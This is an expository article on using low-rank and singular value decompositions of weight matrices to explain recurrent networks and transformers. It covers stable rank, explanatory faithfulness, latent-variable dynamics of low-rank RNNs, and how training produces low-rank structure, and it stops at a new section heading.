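# Low-rank decompositions of network weights as explanations of recurrent networks and transformers

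## Rank, modes and the two kinds of network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Each table is a matrix, which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. We learn almost nothing about how the network works by reading the raw entries, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, look for shorter descriptions of the matrices. One method is low-rank decomposition, in which the researcher writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms and, if a few are much stronger than the others, studies only those.

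### A matrix as a sum of modes

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 4) and (0, 1) into (0, 5). Those outputs point in different directions, so A has rank 2. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) has rank 1, because every output is a multiple of (1, 3). Any rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. This one is the column (1, 3) times the row (1, 1).

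The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one terms whose input directions are perpendicular to one another, and whose output directions are too. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works it out for A:

| Term | Input direction | Output direction | Strength | Rows of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3)/√10 | √45 ≈ 6.7 | (1.5, 1.5), (4.5, 4.5) |
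| 2 | (−1, 1)/√2 | (−3, 1)/√10 | √5 ≈ 2.2 | (1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) |

The two terms add up to A exactly, and their strengths are the singular values. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) calls each SVD term of a recurrent network a mode, and we use the same word here. A mode measures how much of the input lies along its input direction (the direction it "reads"), multiplies that amount by its strength, and outputs the result along its output direction (the direction it "writes").

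Rank truncation keeps the k strongest modes and drops the others. With k = 1, A becomes the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and no other rank-one matrix is closer to A. The squared entries of A sum to 50, and the first mode accounts for 45 of that, but the error depends on the input. For the input (1, 1), both matrices return (3, 9). For (1, −1), A returns (3, −1) while the truncated matrix returns (0, 0). Testing only multiples of (1, 1) would therefore not reveal any error.

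The SVD is one of many ways to split a matrix into rank-one terms. For example, A also equals the column (3, 4) times the row (1, 0), plus the column (0, 5) times the row (0, 1). The SVD is the split whose directions are perpendicular and whose terms are ordered by strength. Both properties depend only on the matrix, and it's an open question in any given network whether these directions and their ordering match the way the network uses the matrix.

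Rank itself is too brittle to describe trained weights, since the slightest noise makes a matrix full rank. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the weight matrices of well-trained networks keep full rank in nearly every case, yet shrink by a softer measure, the stable rank:

stable rank of W = ‖W‖_F² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here ‖W‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of W, and σ₁ is its largest singular value. The stable rank of A is 50/45, or about 1.1. Stable rank never exceeds rank, and the two are equal when all the non-zero singular values are equal (Dobson and Ragni, 2026, *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*). Intuitively, stable rank measures how spread out the singular values are (*MSign*, 2026).

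A low stable rank doesn't mean that a few modes are enough, though. A matrix with one mode of strength 10 and a hundred modes of strength 1 has a stable rank of 2, but half of its squared weight is in the hundred weak modes. An edition of *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* that starts from image compression points out that most images have full rank but many small singular values, which a compressor can set to zero because the eye won't notice. In a network, whether weak modes can be dropped depends on how dropping them affects the rest of the computation.

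### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of activity, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the standard form, which Dobson and Ragni trace to Jeffrey Elman, the update is

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + B x_t + b)

where h_t is the hidden state at step t, x_t the input, b a constant vector, and φ a non-linear function such as tanh that acts on each unit separately. W is the recurrent matrix. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j at one step drives unit i at the next. Earlier inputs can affect the present only through W, so whatever the network remembers or accumulates depends on it.

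Neuroscientists, who use these networks as models of brain circuits, usually prefer a version in continuous time:

τ dx/dt = −x + W φ(x) + B u

The activity x decays at a rate set by τ while the recurrent matrix and the inputs u drive it. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) train networks of this form with added noise in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) analyse a closely related model in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*.

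In a recurrent network, one matrix governs all of the internal dynamics, which makes it attractive to decompose. But the matrix is applied repeatedly, so an error that looks negligible in a single multiplication can have lasting effects. One example, from the chapter that works through A, is a four-by-four matrix whose only non-zero entries are 1, 2 and 3, just above the diagonal. Applying this matrix four times reduces any input to zero. Adding an entry of 1/60,000 in the bottom-left corner creates a fourth mode, of strength 1/60,000, which any truncation would drop first. With this mode, the signal never vanishes completely, but returns after every fourth step at a ten-thousandth of its previous size.

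### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current large language models, have no recurrent matrix. Dobson and Ragni note that eliminating recurrence lets hardware process an entire sequence at once. Most interpretability researchers work from the account of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to the vector. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate.

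An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. Two matrix products describe what a head does. The QK matrix scores each pair of positions, and softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them into positive weights that sum to one. Those weights set how much each position attends to the positions before it. The OV matrix determines what the head copies. The head multiplies the vectors it attends to by this matrix and adds the weighted result to the residual stream. Heads often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream can have tens of thousands in a large model. A 64-dimensional head therefore has QK and OV matrices of rank at most 64, even without truncation.

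An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (called a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them. Each layer starts with layer normalisation, which rescales the vector.

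Truncating a transformer means truncating many different matrices that act in sequence. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers, each with its own weight matrices. Truncating a matrix in an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer, and the softmax, the normalisation and the MLP non-linearities can each damp or amplify that change.

A further difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the network represents as a direction. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one, and they infer that the layers communicate in superposition. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Three features might lie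 in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, for instance, but the SVD can have at most two perpendicular directions in that plane. Some mode will then blend features, however clean the decomposition looks.

### Three things called low-rank

Papers in this area use "low-rank" to describe a constraint on training, an edit made after training, or a property of activity, and results about one of these often don't hold for another.

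The simplest case is a constraint on rank. *JEDI* (2026), a method for fitting recurrent networks to recordings of neural activity, writes the recurrent matrix as a product of two thin matrices, one with R columns and the other with R rows, so training can't raise the rank above R. The few modes make up the whole recurrent matrix, so nothing has been discarded. The term "low-rank" is used a little loosely even here. In the "low-rank recurrent networks" of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, the recurrent matrix is the sum of a low-rank part and a random part, and it generally has full rank.

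Low-rank editing starts with a network trained without a limit on rank. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes the usual recipe in model compression, which is to train the full model, approximate its matrices with an SVD or a similar method, and then fine-tune the smaller model to recover accuracy. Fine-tuning makes sense when the goal is a small network that works, but it complicates explanation because it produces a new network, and a true account of the new network may not be true of the original.

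Low-dimensional activity is a separate property, because it concerns the states a network visits. Researchers usually measure it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Krause and colleagues trained 100-unit recurrent networks with no rank limit. The singular values of the recurrent matrices fell off slowly, so the weights were high-dimensional, yet fewer than ten dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in activity. Low-dimensional activity is therefore poor evidence of low-rank weights.

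It's also poor evidence that the remaining dimensions do nothing. Hawes and Nolan trained agents to find a reward on a track, on some trials with no cue except their own speed. The recurrent weights had full rank, and the first two principal components of the activity were enough to decode the agent's position. But holding the sixth component fixed cut performance on the uncued trials by 93%, even though it accounted for only 4.1% of the variance.

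A network dominated by one strong mode can also have high-dimensional activity. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, Wan and Rosenbaum (2025) studied linear recurrent networks with one very strong mode plus weak random weights, driven by high-dimensional input. When the strong mode read and wrote the same direction, with negative sign, the response was high-dimensional. Feedback suppressed activity along that direction, leaving the variance there more than 132 times smaller than along a random one. At equilibrium the response to input x is z = (I − W)⁻¹x, so a mode of strength 10 that opposes its own input divides that input by about 11. When the strong mode instead read one direction and wrote a perpendicular one, a single component captured over 40% of the variance. The singular values were the same in both cases, so they don't determine the dimension of the activity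 on their own. The analysis covers small deviations around a stable state, and a network without outside input can behave differently.

Language models seem to resemble Krause's networks in this respect. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) says that they have high-rank weights but low-rank features (internal activity), and that truncating the weights directly leads to large reconstruction errors.

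### Readable and faithful

A description with fewer modes is shorter and usually easier to read, but that doesn't make it correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's readability and plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction). In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge will act on it.

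Matching outputs isn't enough either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over some distribution of inputs to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's. This definition applies directly to truncation, since we can run the full and truncated networks on the same inputs and compare their internal states as well as their outputs.

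The definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree and ties it to a set of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness has to be graded because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong somewhere. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat this as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the least complex explanation whose error stays below a chosen tolerance. For truncation, complexity is roughly the number of modes k. It is harder to decide how to measure the error and on which inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, as happened with A and the input (1, −1). There is no settled general test of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),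 researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

The case for describing a network by a few modes therefore depends on whether weights with few modes are really easier to interpret, and whether a researcher's interpretation of them is true of the original network. If the network was trained under a rank limit, the modes are its actual weights, so only the interpretation can be wrong. That is still a risk, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" until someone has tested it. If the modes come from truncation, the discarded part of the weights may also affect the network's behavior, so a safety claim that a model never behaves in some way has to cover that part too.

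## How a low-rank recurrent matrix shows its computation

When a recurrent network has only a few modes, it is unusually easy to use them to explain what the network does. For example, a network with thousands of units, one mode and one input obeys two equations that can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### From N equations to two

Take the continuous-time network introduced above, with N units and a single input u(t), so that B is one column, b. Suppose that the recurrent matrix has one mode:

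W = m nᵀ / N

Here m is the direction the mode writes and n the direction it reads. The factor 1/N keeps the quantities below at an ordinary size when N is large. The activity x then follows

τ dx/dt = −x + m · (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(x_j) + b u(t)

The sum over j is a single number. The recurrent connections can therefore push the activity only along m, and the input can push it only along b. If e is the part of x outside the plane of m and b, its equation is just τ de/dt = −e, so e shrinks to less than 1% of its starting size within 5τ. From then on, two coordinates describe the state of all N units:

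x = κ m + v b

Substituting this into the equation and matching the coefficients of m and b gives

τ dv/dt = −v + u

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(κ m_j + v b_j)

The coordinate v is a smoothed copy of the input. The coordinate κ is the latent variable of the mode, and its equation contains everything the recurrent connections contribute. We haven't approximated anything so far. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that equations of this kind hold for a low-rank network of any finite size, whatever the entries of its connectivity vectors.

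If the units are linear, so that φ(x) = x, the sum splits into two inner products:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + σ_nm κ + σ_nb v

The overlap of n and m, σ_nm = (1/N) Σ_j n_j m_j, sets how strongly the mode drives itself. When σ_nm = 0, κ decays as fast as the activity of a single unit would. When σ_nm = 0.9, the decay takes ten times as long, and when σ_nm is above 1, κ grows without limit. The overlap of n and b, σ_nb, is defined the same way and sets how much of the input the mode picks up.

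With tanh units, the sum doesn't split like this in general. It does in one well-studied case, where N is large and the entries of the vectors follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero:

(1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(x_j) ≈ γ (σ_nm κ + σ_nb v)

The gain γ is the average slope of φ across the units. For tanh it is close to 1 when activity is weak and falls towards 0 as the units saturate, so the network behaves like the linear one with feedback that weakens as activity grows. The gain itself depends on how widely activity varies across units, which is

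Δ = σ_mm κ² + σ_bb v² + 2 σ_mb κ v

The case of R modes works the same way. Each mode r has its own vectors m⁽ʳ⁾ and n⁽ʳ⁾ and its own latent variable:

τ dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + (1/N) Σ_j n_j⁽ʳ⁾ φ(Σ_s κ_s m_j⁽ˢ⁾ + v b_j)

The overlap of n⁽ʳ⁾ with m⁽ˢ⁾ sets how strongly mode s drives mode r. These overlaps form an R-by-R matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as W (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn). For a thousand-unit network of rank three, a researcher can get the non-zero eigenvalues from a three-by-three matrix.

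The single mode's singular value, ‖m‖‖n‖/N, does not depend on the angle between m and n, but the feedback does. This is why Wan and Rosenbaum's networks could share their singular values and still respond so differently. Wan and Rosenbaum also point to a limit of the argument based on the plane of m and b. Several studies that found low-dimensional dynamics in low-rank networks left out noise and external input, or assumed input aligned with the network's structure. With R modes and many separate inputs, activity can occupy R dimensions plus one for each input, and independent noise in every unit spreads it over all N dimensions.

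### A one-bit memory

Let every entry of m be 1 and every entry of n be 1.5. Every entry of W is then 1.5/N. The mode has strength 1.5, and the overlap of n and m is also 1.5. Since m is the same for all units, they all settle to the same activity κ, and without input

τ dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5 tanh κ

The network is at rest where κ = 1.5 tanh κ. The solutions, called fixed points, are 0 and about ±1.29. Near 0, tanh κ is almost equal to κ, so 1.5 tanh κ − κ is about 0.5κ and any small deviation grows. Near ±1.29, tanh is much flatter, so deviations die away. Unless κ starts at exactly 0, it settles at about 1.29 or −1.29, depending on its initial sign, so the network stores one bit.

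If the input adds the same amount u to every unit, it also adds u to the right-hand side. A strong enough pulse carries κ across 0 and rewrites the bit. The same curve determines how strong the pulse must be. The difference 1.5 tanh κ − κ peaks at about 0.21, when κ is about 0.66, so a negative input that never exceeds 0.2 in size can't erase a stored positive bit, however long it lasts or however it varies. This holds for infinitely many input sequences, so testing on examples could not have established it.

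The network can store a bit only if the strength s is above 1. When s is 1 or less, s tanh κ is smaller in magnitude than κ for every nonzero κ, so 0 is the only fixed point and all activity decays to it. At s = 0.9, a trace of the input still lasts for roughly 10τ. The threshold matters to anyone who works with approximate weights, because the matrices for s = 1.02 and s = 0.98 differ by only 4%, yet the network has two stable states near ±0.25 with the first and a single stable state at 0 with the second.

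The memory depends on the overlap between m and n as much as on the singular value. If we keep m and flip the sign of n in half of the units, the matrix still has rank one and a singular value of 1.5. But the two halves of the sum now cancel, so the equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −κ, and the network loses the memory as κ decays to zero.

### One mode in a random network

The recurrent matrix of a trained network is seldom just a single mode. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks whose recurrent matrix is a single mode plus a matrix of random entries with variance g²/N. The random part alone makes activity die out if g is below 1 and fluctuate chaotically if g is above 1. The mode alone produces two stable states once the overlap of m and n exceeds 1. With both parts, the network can be quiet, chaotic or bistable. It can also be in a mixed regime, where activity stays in one of two states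 on average while individual units fluctuate chaotically around it.

They derived this with mean-field theory, which replaces the random input to each unit with noise of the same mean and variance. The latent equation still holds, but it describes an average over random matrices. As g grows, the noise lowers the average slope of the units and κ shrinks. In simulated networks of 3,500 units, the activity evoked by a step input lay mainly in the plane of m and b, as the theory predicted. Activity outside that plane increased with g.

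The same geometry can be used to design a network. Suppose a network should produce an output after stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, where each stimulus is a random input vector and the output is a weighted sum of activity with weights w. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set n equal to the vector for A and m equal to w. Random vectors in a large network are nearly perpendicular, so B barely overlaps with n. A overlaps strongly with n, so it drives activity along w and produces an output. Anyone could tell from m and n which stimulus triggers the response, without running the network. The random part of the connectivity adds an error to the output that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of units.

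To detect a noisy signal above a threshold, they gave m and n a shared component, which makes the network bistable like the memory above. The network responds only when the input pushes it out of its lower state. As the overlap between m and n approaches the critical value, the network averages its input over longer periods and its threshold falls towards zero.

The theory assumes that the low-rank part is weak, with entries of order 1/N, and independent of the random part. Training doesn't guarantee either condition. Echo-state networks and FORCE learning both train a random network by adding a feedback loop from its output. This loop adds a low-rank part that is correlated with the random weights and may be strong compared to them. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic report that their approach still described such networks well when the task was to produce a constant output.

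They end by conjecturing that, since an SVD can approximate any matrix by a few strong modes, those modes may determine the low-dimensional dynamics and the computation of recurrent networks in general. They call this a working hypothesis and leave open the conditions under which it holds. The derivation above supports a much narrower claim, because it requires W to have few modes, or at least a remainder that behaves like independent noise. The remainder of a trained matrix may be neither small nor random.

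### Several populations

The number of modes determines how many latent variables there are, but it is much less informative about what those variables can do. Beiran and colleagues separated the two questions by sorting the units into populations, each with its own Gaussian distribution of connectivity entries.

A network with one population centred on zero has few possible dynamics, whatever its rank. Each distinct real eigenvalue above 1 of the overlap matrix creates a pair of fixed points, but only the pair for the largest eigenvalue is stable. The other pairs attract activity along some directions and repel it along others. A pair of complex eigenvalues σ ± iω with σ above 1 produces a steady oscillation at frequency ω/σ, in units of 1/τ, provided no other eigenvalue has a larger real part. So a rank-ten network of this kind can store one bit in its stable states, the same as a rank-one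 network.

If two modes have exactly the same overlap, the large-network equations predict a ring of stable states, which could store an angle. In simulations with 1,000 units, however, chance correlations between the vectors broke the symmetry and usually left only two stable points on the ring, and activity drifted slowly along it towards one of them. The exact sum over units includes this drift, but the Gaussian version of the equation leaves it out.

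A network with a single mode can have three stable states if its units form two populations, whereas one population allows only two. Suppose one half of the units has an overlap of −4 and large entries in m, and the other half has an overlap of +4 and small entries in m. Near κ = 0 both halves respond fully and the average overlap is 0, so the resting state is stable. As κ grows, the first half saturates and stops contributing to the average. The feedback is then about 2 (half of 4), which is well above 1 and enough to sustain activity away from 0.

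Training can produce the same design. *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* describes a rank-one network trained on a working-memory task. Plotting the change in κ against κ revealed three stable fixed points, and fitting two Gaussians to the connectivity entries identified the populations that produced them. One population, with negative overlap and a large spread in m, produced the fixed point at 0 and was saturated elsewhere. The other, with positive overlap, produced the two outer fixed points.

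Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region to any accuracy, under mild conditions on the system and on φ. The theorem does not specify how many populations are needed. Low rank therefore does not guarantee that a network's dynamics are simple to interpret. The dynamics of a rank-one network can always be plotted as a single curve, but that curve may have fifty fixed points.

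### Context-dependent decisions

Populations (classes of cells) matter most when a network must use an input in one situation and ignore the same input in another. Dubreuil et al. (2019), in *Disentangling the Roles of Dimensionality and Cell Classes in Neural Computations*, trained networks on neuroscience tasks and looked for the smallest rank and the fewest populations sufficient to perform them. They concluded that the rank sets the space in which the dynamics can unfold, and that having several populations lets the network switch between different dynamics within that space.

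The latent equation shows why. Suppose a network receives two streams of evidence, A and B, and a cue for which one to judge. In a rank-one network with a single Gaussian population, one gain γ multiplies both σ_nA and σ_nB. The cue can raise or lower γ, but the ratio of the two stays the same, so the network can't listen to A in one context and B in the other. With two populations there are two gains. Let the first population carry the overlap with A and the second the overlap with B, and let each cue push the other stream's population into saturation. With made-up gains of 0.9 for the responsive population and 0.1 for the saturated one, two populations of equal size and overlaps of 1, the effective overlaps are:

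| Network | Cue A: stream A | Cue A: stream B | Cue B: stream A | Cue B: stream B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| First population silenced | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |

The second row is a prediction about an ablation. Silencing the first population should ruin decisions about A while leaving B's route into the mode intact. (If that population also contributes to the mode's feedback on itself, the network will hold its evidence less well in both contexts.)

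A network can also be context-dependent without separate populations. In Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's rank-two network, each mode responds to one stimulus, and the cue shifts the threshold of that mode's bistable response. But this network only has to report whether the relevant signal is above a threshold, which is a different task from choosing between left and right based on which side has more evidence.

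*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min) studies a task of that second kind, modelled on an experiment with rats. The animals heard a stream of clicks and had to judge either where most of them came from or whether most were high-pitched. A network can solve this task in two ways. In input modulation, the context changes how the network represents the clicks, so that only the relevant feature lines up with the direction from which the network accumulates evidence. Alternatively, the context can change that direction, which researchers call the selection vector, and leave the representation alone.

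Zhang and colleagues trained many rank-one networks on the task. The networks succeeded, but always by input modulation, and the selection vector stayed the same across contexts. It could not change because everything that accumulates in a rank-one network must first pass through n, whose weights are fixed. To get the other mechanism, in which the selection vector changes with context, they designed a rank-three network. Each feature first passes through its own mode and then into the mode that accumulates evidence, so the context can act on the intermediate step.

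The standard plots of average activity looked alike for the two mechanisms. Someone who fits a rank-one network to recordings from an animal or a larger network will therefore find input modulation even if the original uses the other mechanism, and the fitted network might still make all the right choices.

### What becomes exact or cheap

In a full network with N units, researchers look for fixed points by starting a numerical search from many states, and they can't be sure they have found them all. With one latent variable, they only have to search a line. For tanh units, the size of the recurrent term can't exceed the average absolute value of the entries of n, so without input every fixed point lies in a known interval, from −1.5 to 1.5 in the memory example. The slope of the recurrent term is also limited, to at most the average absolute value of n_j m_j. A fine enough scan can therefore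 rule out fixed points everywhere except in narrow intervals around the ones it finds. Whether a fixed point is stable depends on the eigenvalues of an R-by-R matrix, since activity in all other directions decays at rate 1/τ.

The flow field shows where activity moves from each state. It is equally easy to draw for one latent variable (as a curve) and for two (as arrows on a plane). A constant input changes the flow field, and comparing the diagrams with and without the input shows which stable states it creates or removes.

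The equation also gives the effect of silencing units, because we only need to leave their terms out of the sum. Silencing a fraction f of the units in the memory network reduces the strength from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − f). Silencing a fifth of them moves the stored values from ±1.29 to about ±0.79, and the memory disappears once a third are silenced. In a network without a rank limit, a researcher would have to run the ablation to find this out, and repeat it for every starting state of interest.

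The number of evaluations needed to scan the latent space grows exponentially with rank. With 1,000 values per latent variable, a scan takes a million evaluations at rank two and 10¹⁵ at rank five. The reduced equations remain exact at any rank and still take little compute to simulate, but showing that a network never enters some state is far harder at rank twenty than at rank two.

### The same function, different learning

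Even an exact account of what a network computes may leave out how it will change with further training. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked this out for a linear rank-one network whose output is a weighted sum of activity with weights w. Training adjusts four vectors: b, m, n and w. Four overlaps fix the output for every possible input:

σ_nm, σ_nb, σ_wm, σ_wb

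Six other quantities, the overlaps σ_mb and σ_wn and the squared lengths of the four vectors, do not affect the output. Ger and Barak call the quantities that affect the output loss-visible and these six loss-invisible, where the loss is the error that training reduces.

The invisible quantities matter because training changes the vectors directly and the overlaps only indirectly. The same effect appears in a much smaller model whose output is a·b times its input, where a and b are trainable numbers. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so the product changes in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model initially learns fifty times faster. In the recurrent network, the squared lengths of m and n affect how fast σ_nm changes in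 the same way. The other two invisible quantities, σ_mb and σ_wn, cause a change in one visible overlap to affect another.

The ten quantities together give a closed set of equations for learning. When the network was trained to imitate a simple filter, these equations reproduced the full network's loss exactly. Ger and Barak then built two networks with identical visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The two networks had the same latent activity and outputs, even with noise added to the input. Their outputs diverged once both began training on the filter task, and only one network got stuck on a plateau for a while.

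In a nonlinear network, the gain γ depends on Δ, which contains σ_mm, σ_bb and σ_mb, so these three become visible, leaving only three invisible quantities: σ_wn and the squared lengths of n and w. The invisible quantities can retain traces of earlier training. Ger and Barak took ten pairs of identical networks and trained one of each pair to hold a bit and the other to integrate a stimulus. They then trained all twenty to imitate the same third network. After they added a little noise to the measured overlaps, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the invisible overlaps, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones. They ran this experiment on the reduced equations, which assume that the vectors stay roughly Gaussian during training. Larger learning rates and the Adam optimiser each broke that assumption in their tests.

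The number of quantities to track also grows with rank, from 21 at rank two to 253 at rank ten, counting one for each pair of vectors and one for each vector's squared length.

An SVD of the recurrent matrix W recovers the product of the lengths of m and n, but not the individual lengths. When training adjusts m and n separately, the speed of learning depends on the sum of their squared lengths, so two networks with the same W can learn differently. Many studies instead train W directly, and Ger and Barak leave that case to future work. To predict what fine-tuning will do to a low-rank network, a researcher therefore needs to know which parameters the training adjusts and their current values, as well as the function they produce.

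## Ways to obtain a recurrent network with few modes

The latent-variable equations hold for any recurrent matrix with few modes, but what they explain depends on where the matrix came from. The modes may make up all of a network's recurrent weights, only the part that training added, or the weights of a second network fitted to imitate the first.

### Training the factors

The most direct method is to write W = MNᵀ, where M and N have one row per unit and R columns, and to train M and N on a task. The researcher chooses the task and R, and the resulting modes explain only the network trained this way. A network trained on the same task without a rank limit may solve it differently, and the limit can rule out a solution, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' rank-one networks.

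Lin and Huang (2023), in *Spiking mode-based neural networks*, trained factors in networks whose units communicate by spikes, as neurons do. Each unit adds up its input, which gradually leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires and resets to zero. Firing is all-or-nothing and so has no useful gradient, and Lin and Huang substituted a smooth curve for the threshold when they computed the weight updates. The weight from unit j to unit i is

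W_ij = Σ_μ λ_μ ξ^in_iμ ξ^out_jμ

Each term of the sum is a mode. It reads one direction, which Lin and Huang call the output mode, ξ^out, and writes another, the input mode, ξ^in, which is the input that each unit receives. The scores λ form a diagonal matrix between the two. Training adjusts the scores and both sets of vectors. Unlike singular values, the scores can be negative, and the vectors don't have to be perpendicular or of length one. A mode with a large score is therefore not necessarily important, since its vectors may be short or another mode may cancel most of its effect. To account for short vectors, Lin and Huang ranked modes by vector length as well as score.

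In a network with 100 units and three modes, training adjusts 603 numbers instead of 10,000 recurrent weights. One such network learned to judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue pointed to. Its activity, plotted along the three modes, moved towards one of four end states, one for each combination of cue and answer, and switching the cue mid-trial redirected it. Lin and Huang's other test, classifying handwritten digits, is weaker evidence about modes. A 200-unit network with a single mode classified about 96.5% of digits correctly, but a 100-unit network with three modes still got close to 89% right after they deleted all of its recurrent weights.

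Factorised training can also produce networks with fewer modes than ordinary training does. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 128-unit networks that had to remember an angle or update it from velocity signals. Networks trained in the ordinary way needed about 23 to 27 modes to account for 99% of the squared weight. Networks trained with factorised weights, with R from 8 to 32, needed about 2 for remembering and 4 for updating, though their accuracy was slightly lower.

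On the memory task, networks with R = 32 often learned more slowly and less reliably than networks with R = 8. Gu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the factors: for any invertible R-by-R matrix A, replacing M with MA and N with N(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product MNᵀ unchanged. Because of this redundancy, W also doesn't determine the columns of M and N, so researchers need a convention, such as the SVD, to choose which R terms to call the modes.

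### Letting gradient descent run freely

Without a rank limit, the final weights may have very few weak modes to spare. By the same 99% measure, Gu and colleagues counted at least 240 modes in 256-unit GRUs and LSTMs, two common recurrent architectures. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, looked instead at what training had changed. They split the final matrix into two parts:

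W = W₀ + ΔW

W₀ is the random starting matrix, with entries of variance g²/N, and ΔW is the change made by training. The networks had 256 tanh units and were trained on three tasks: remembering the sign of the latest pulse in each of two channels, making a context-dependent decision, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. With W₀ left intact, keeping between 2 and 10 modes of ΔW was enough to bring the error below 5% of its initial value, although training could change the matrix in any way.

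The reason is easiest to see in a linear network with a constant input of 1, which enters along a vector m, and an output that reads activity along a vector w. Both vectors are random, with length about 1, and nearly perpendicular. Once activity settles, the output is

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m

Gradient descent on the error (ẑ − z)²/2 moves z towards its target ẑ. If it changes only W, and T is training time, then

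dW/dT = (ẑ − z) · [(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹w] · [mᵀ(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹]

The first bracket is a column vector and the second is a row vector, so the change at any moment has rank one. The accumulated change can gain rank only if both vectors change direction during training.

Suppose first that W₀ = 0. Training starts by adding a multiple of wmᵀ, a mode that maps the input direction m to the output direction w. As this mode grows, Wᵀ mixes some m into the column and some w into the row. No other vectors are involved, so ΔW has rank at most two. The second mode also develops later, because its strength grows as ẑ³T³/12, while the first mode's strength initially grows as ẑT. For a target of 0.5, the second mode is less than 1% as strong as the first at T = 0.5. By a first-order estimate, training finishes at T = 1, before the second mode has much effect.

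With random starting weights, the first change is a multiple of Bᵀw mᵀBᵀ, where B = (I − W₀)⁻¹. This is still one column times one row, even though W₀ has full rank, but both vectors depend on the particular W₀. Schuessler and colleagues calculated that, to first order, the starting weights multiply training time by (1 − g²)². Shuffling the entries of W₀ after training reduces the output to the same fraction of its target, which is 41% for g = 0.6. Shuffling W₀ also badly degraded performance in the three nonlinear tasks, unless the starting weights were very weak.

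The modes of ΔW therefore describe how training changed the network, but explaining what the trained network computes also requires W₀. We also can't treat W₀ as independent background noise, the way the simplest theory of a mode plus a random matrix does.

The same split worked in a two-layer LSTM that Schuessler and colleagues trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with 256 units per layer. Ten modes of the change preserved the final accuracy as long as W₀ stayed in place. When they truncated the full matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the modes to come close. The derivation doesn't cover this case, so the low rank here is an experimental finding. (Auditors can make a similar split in a fine-tuned language model, with the pretrained weights as W₀.)

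### Fitting a surrogate to activity

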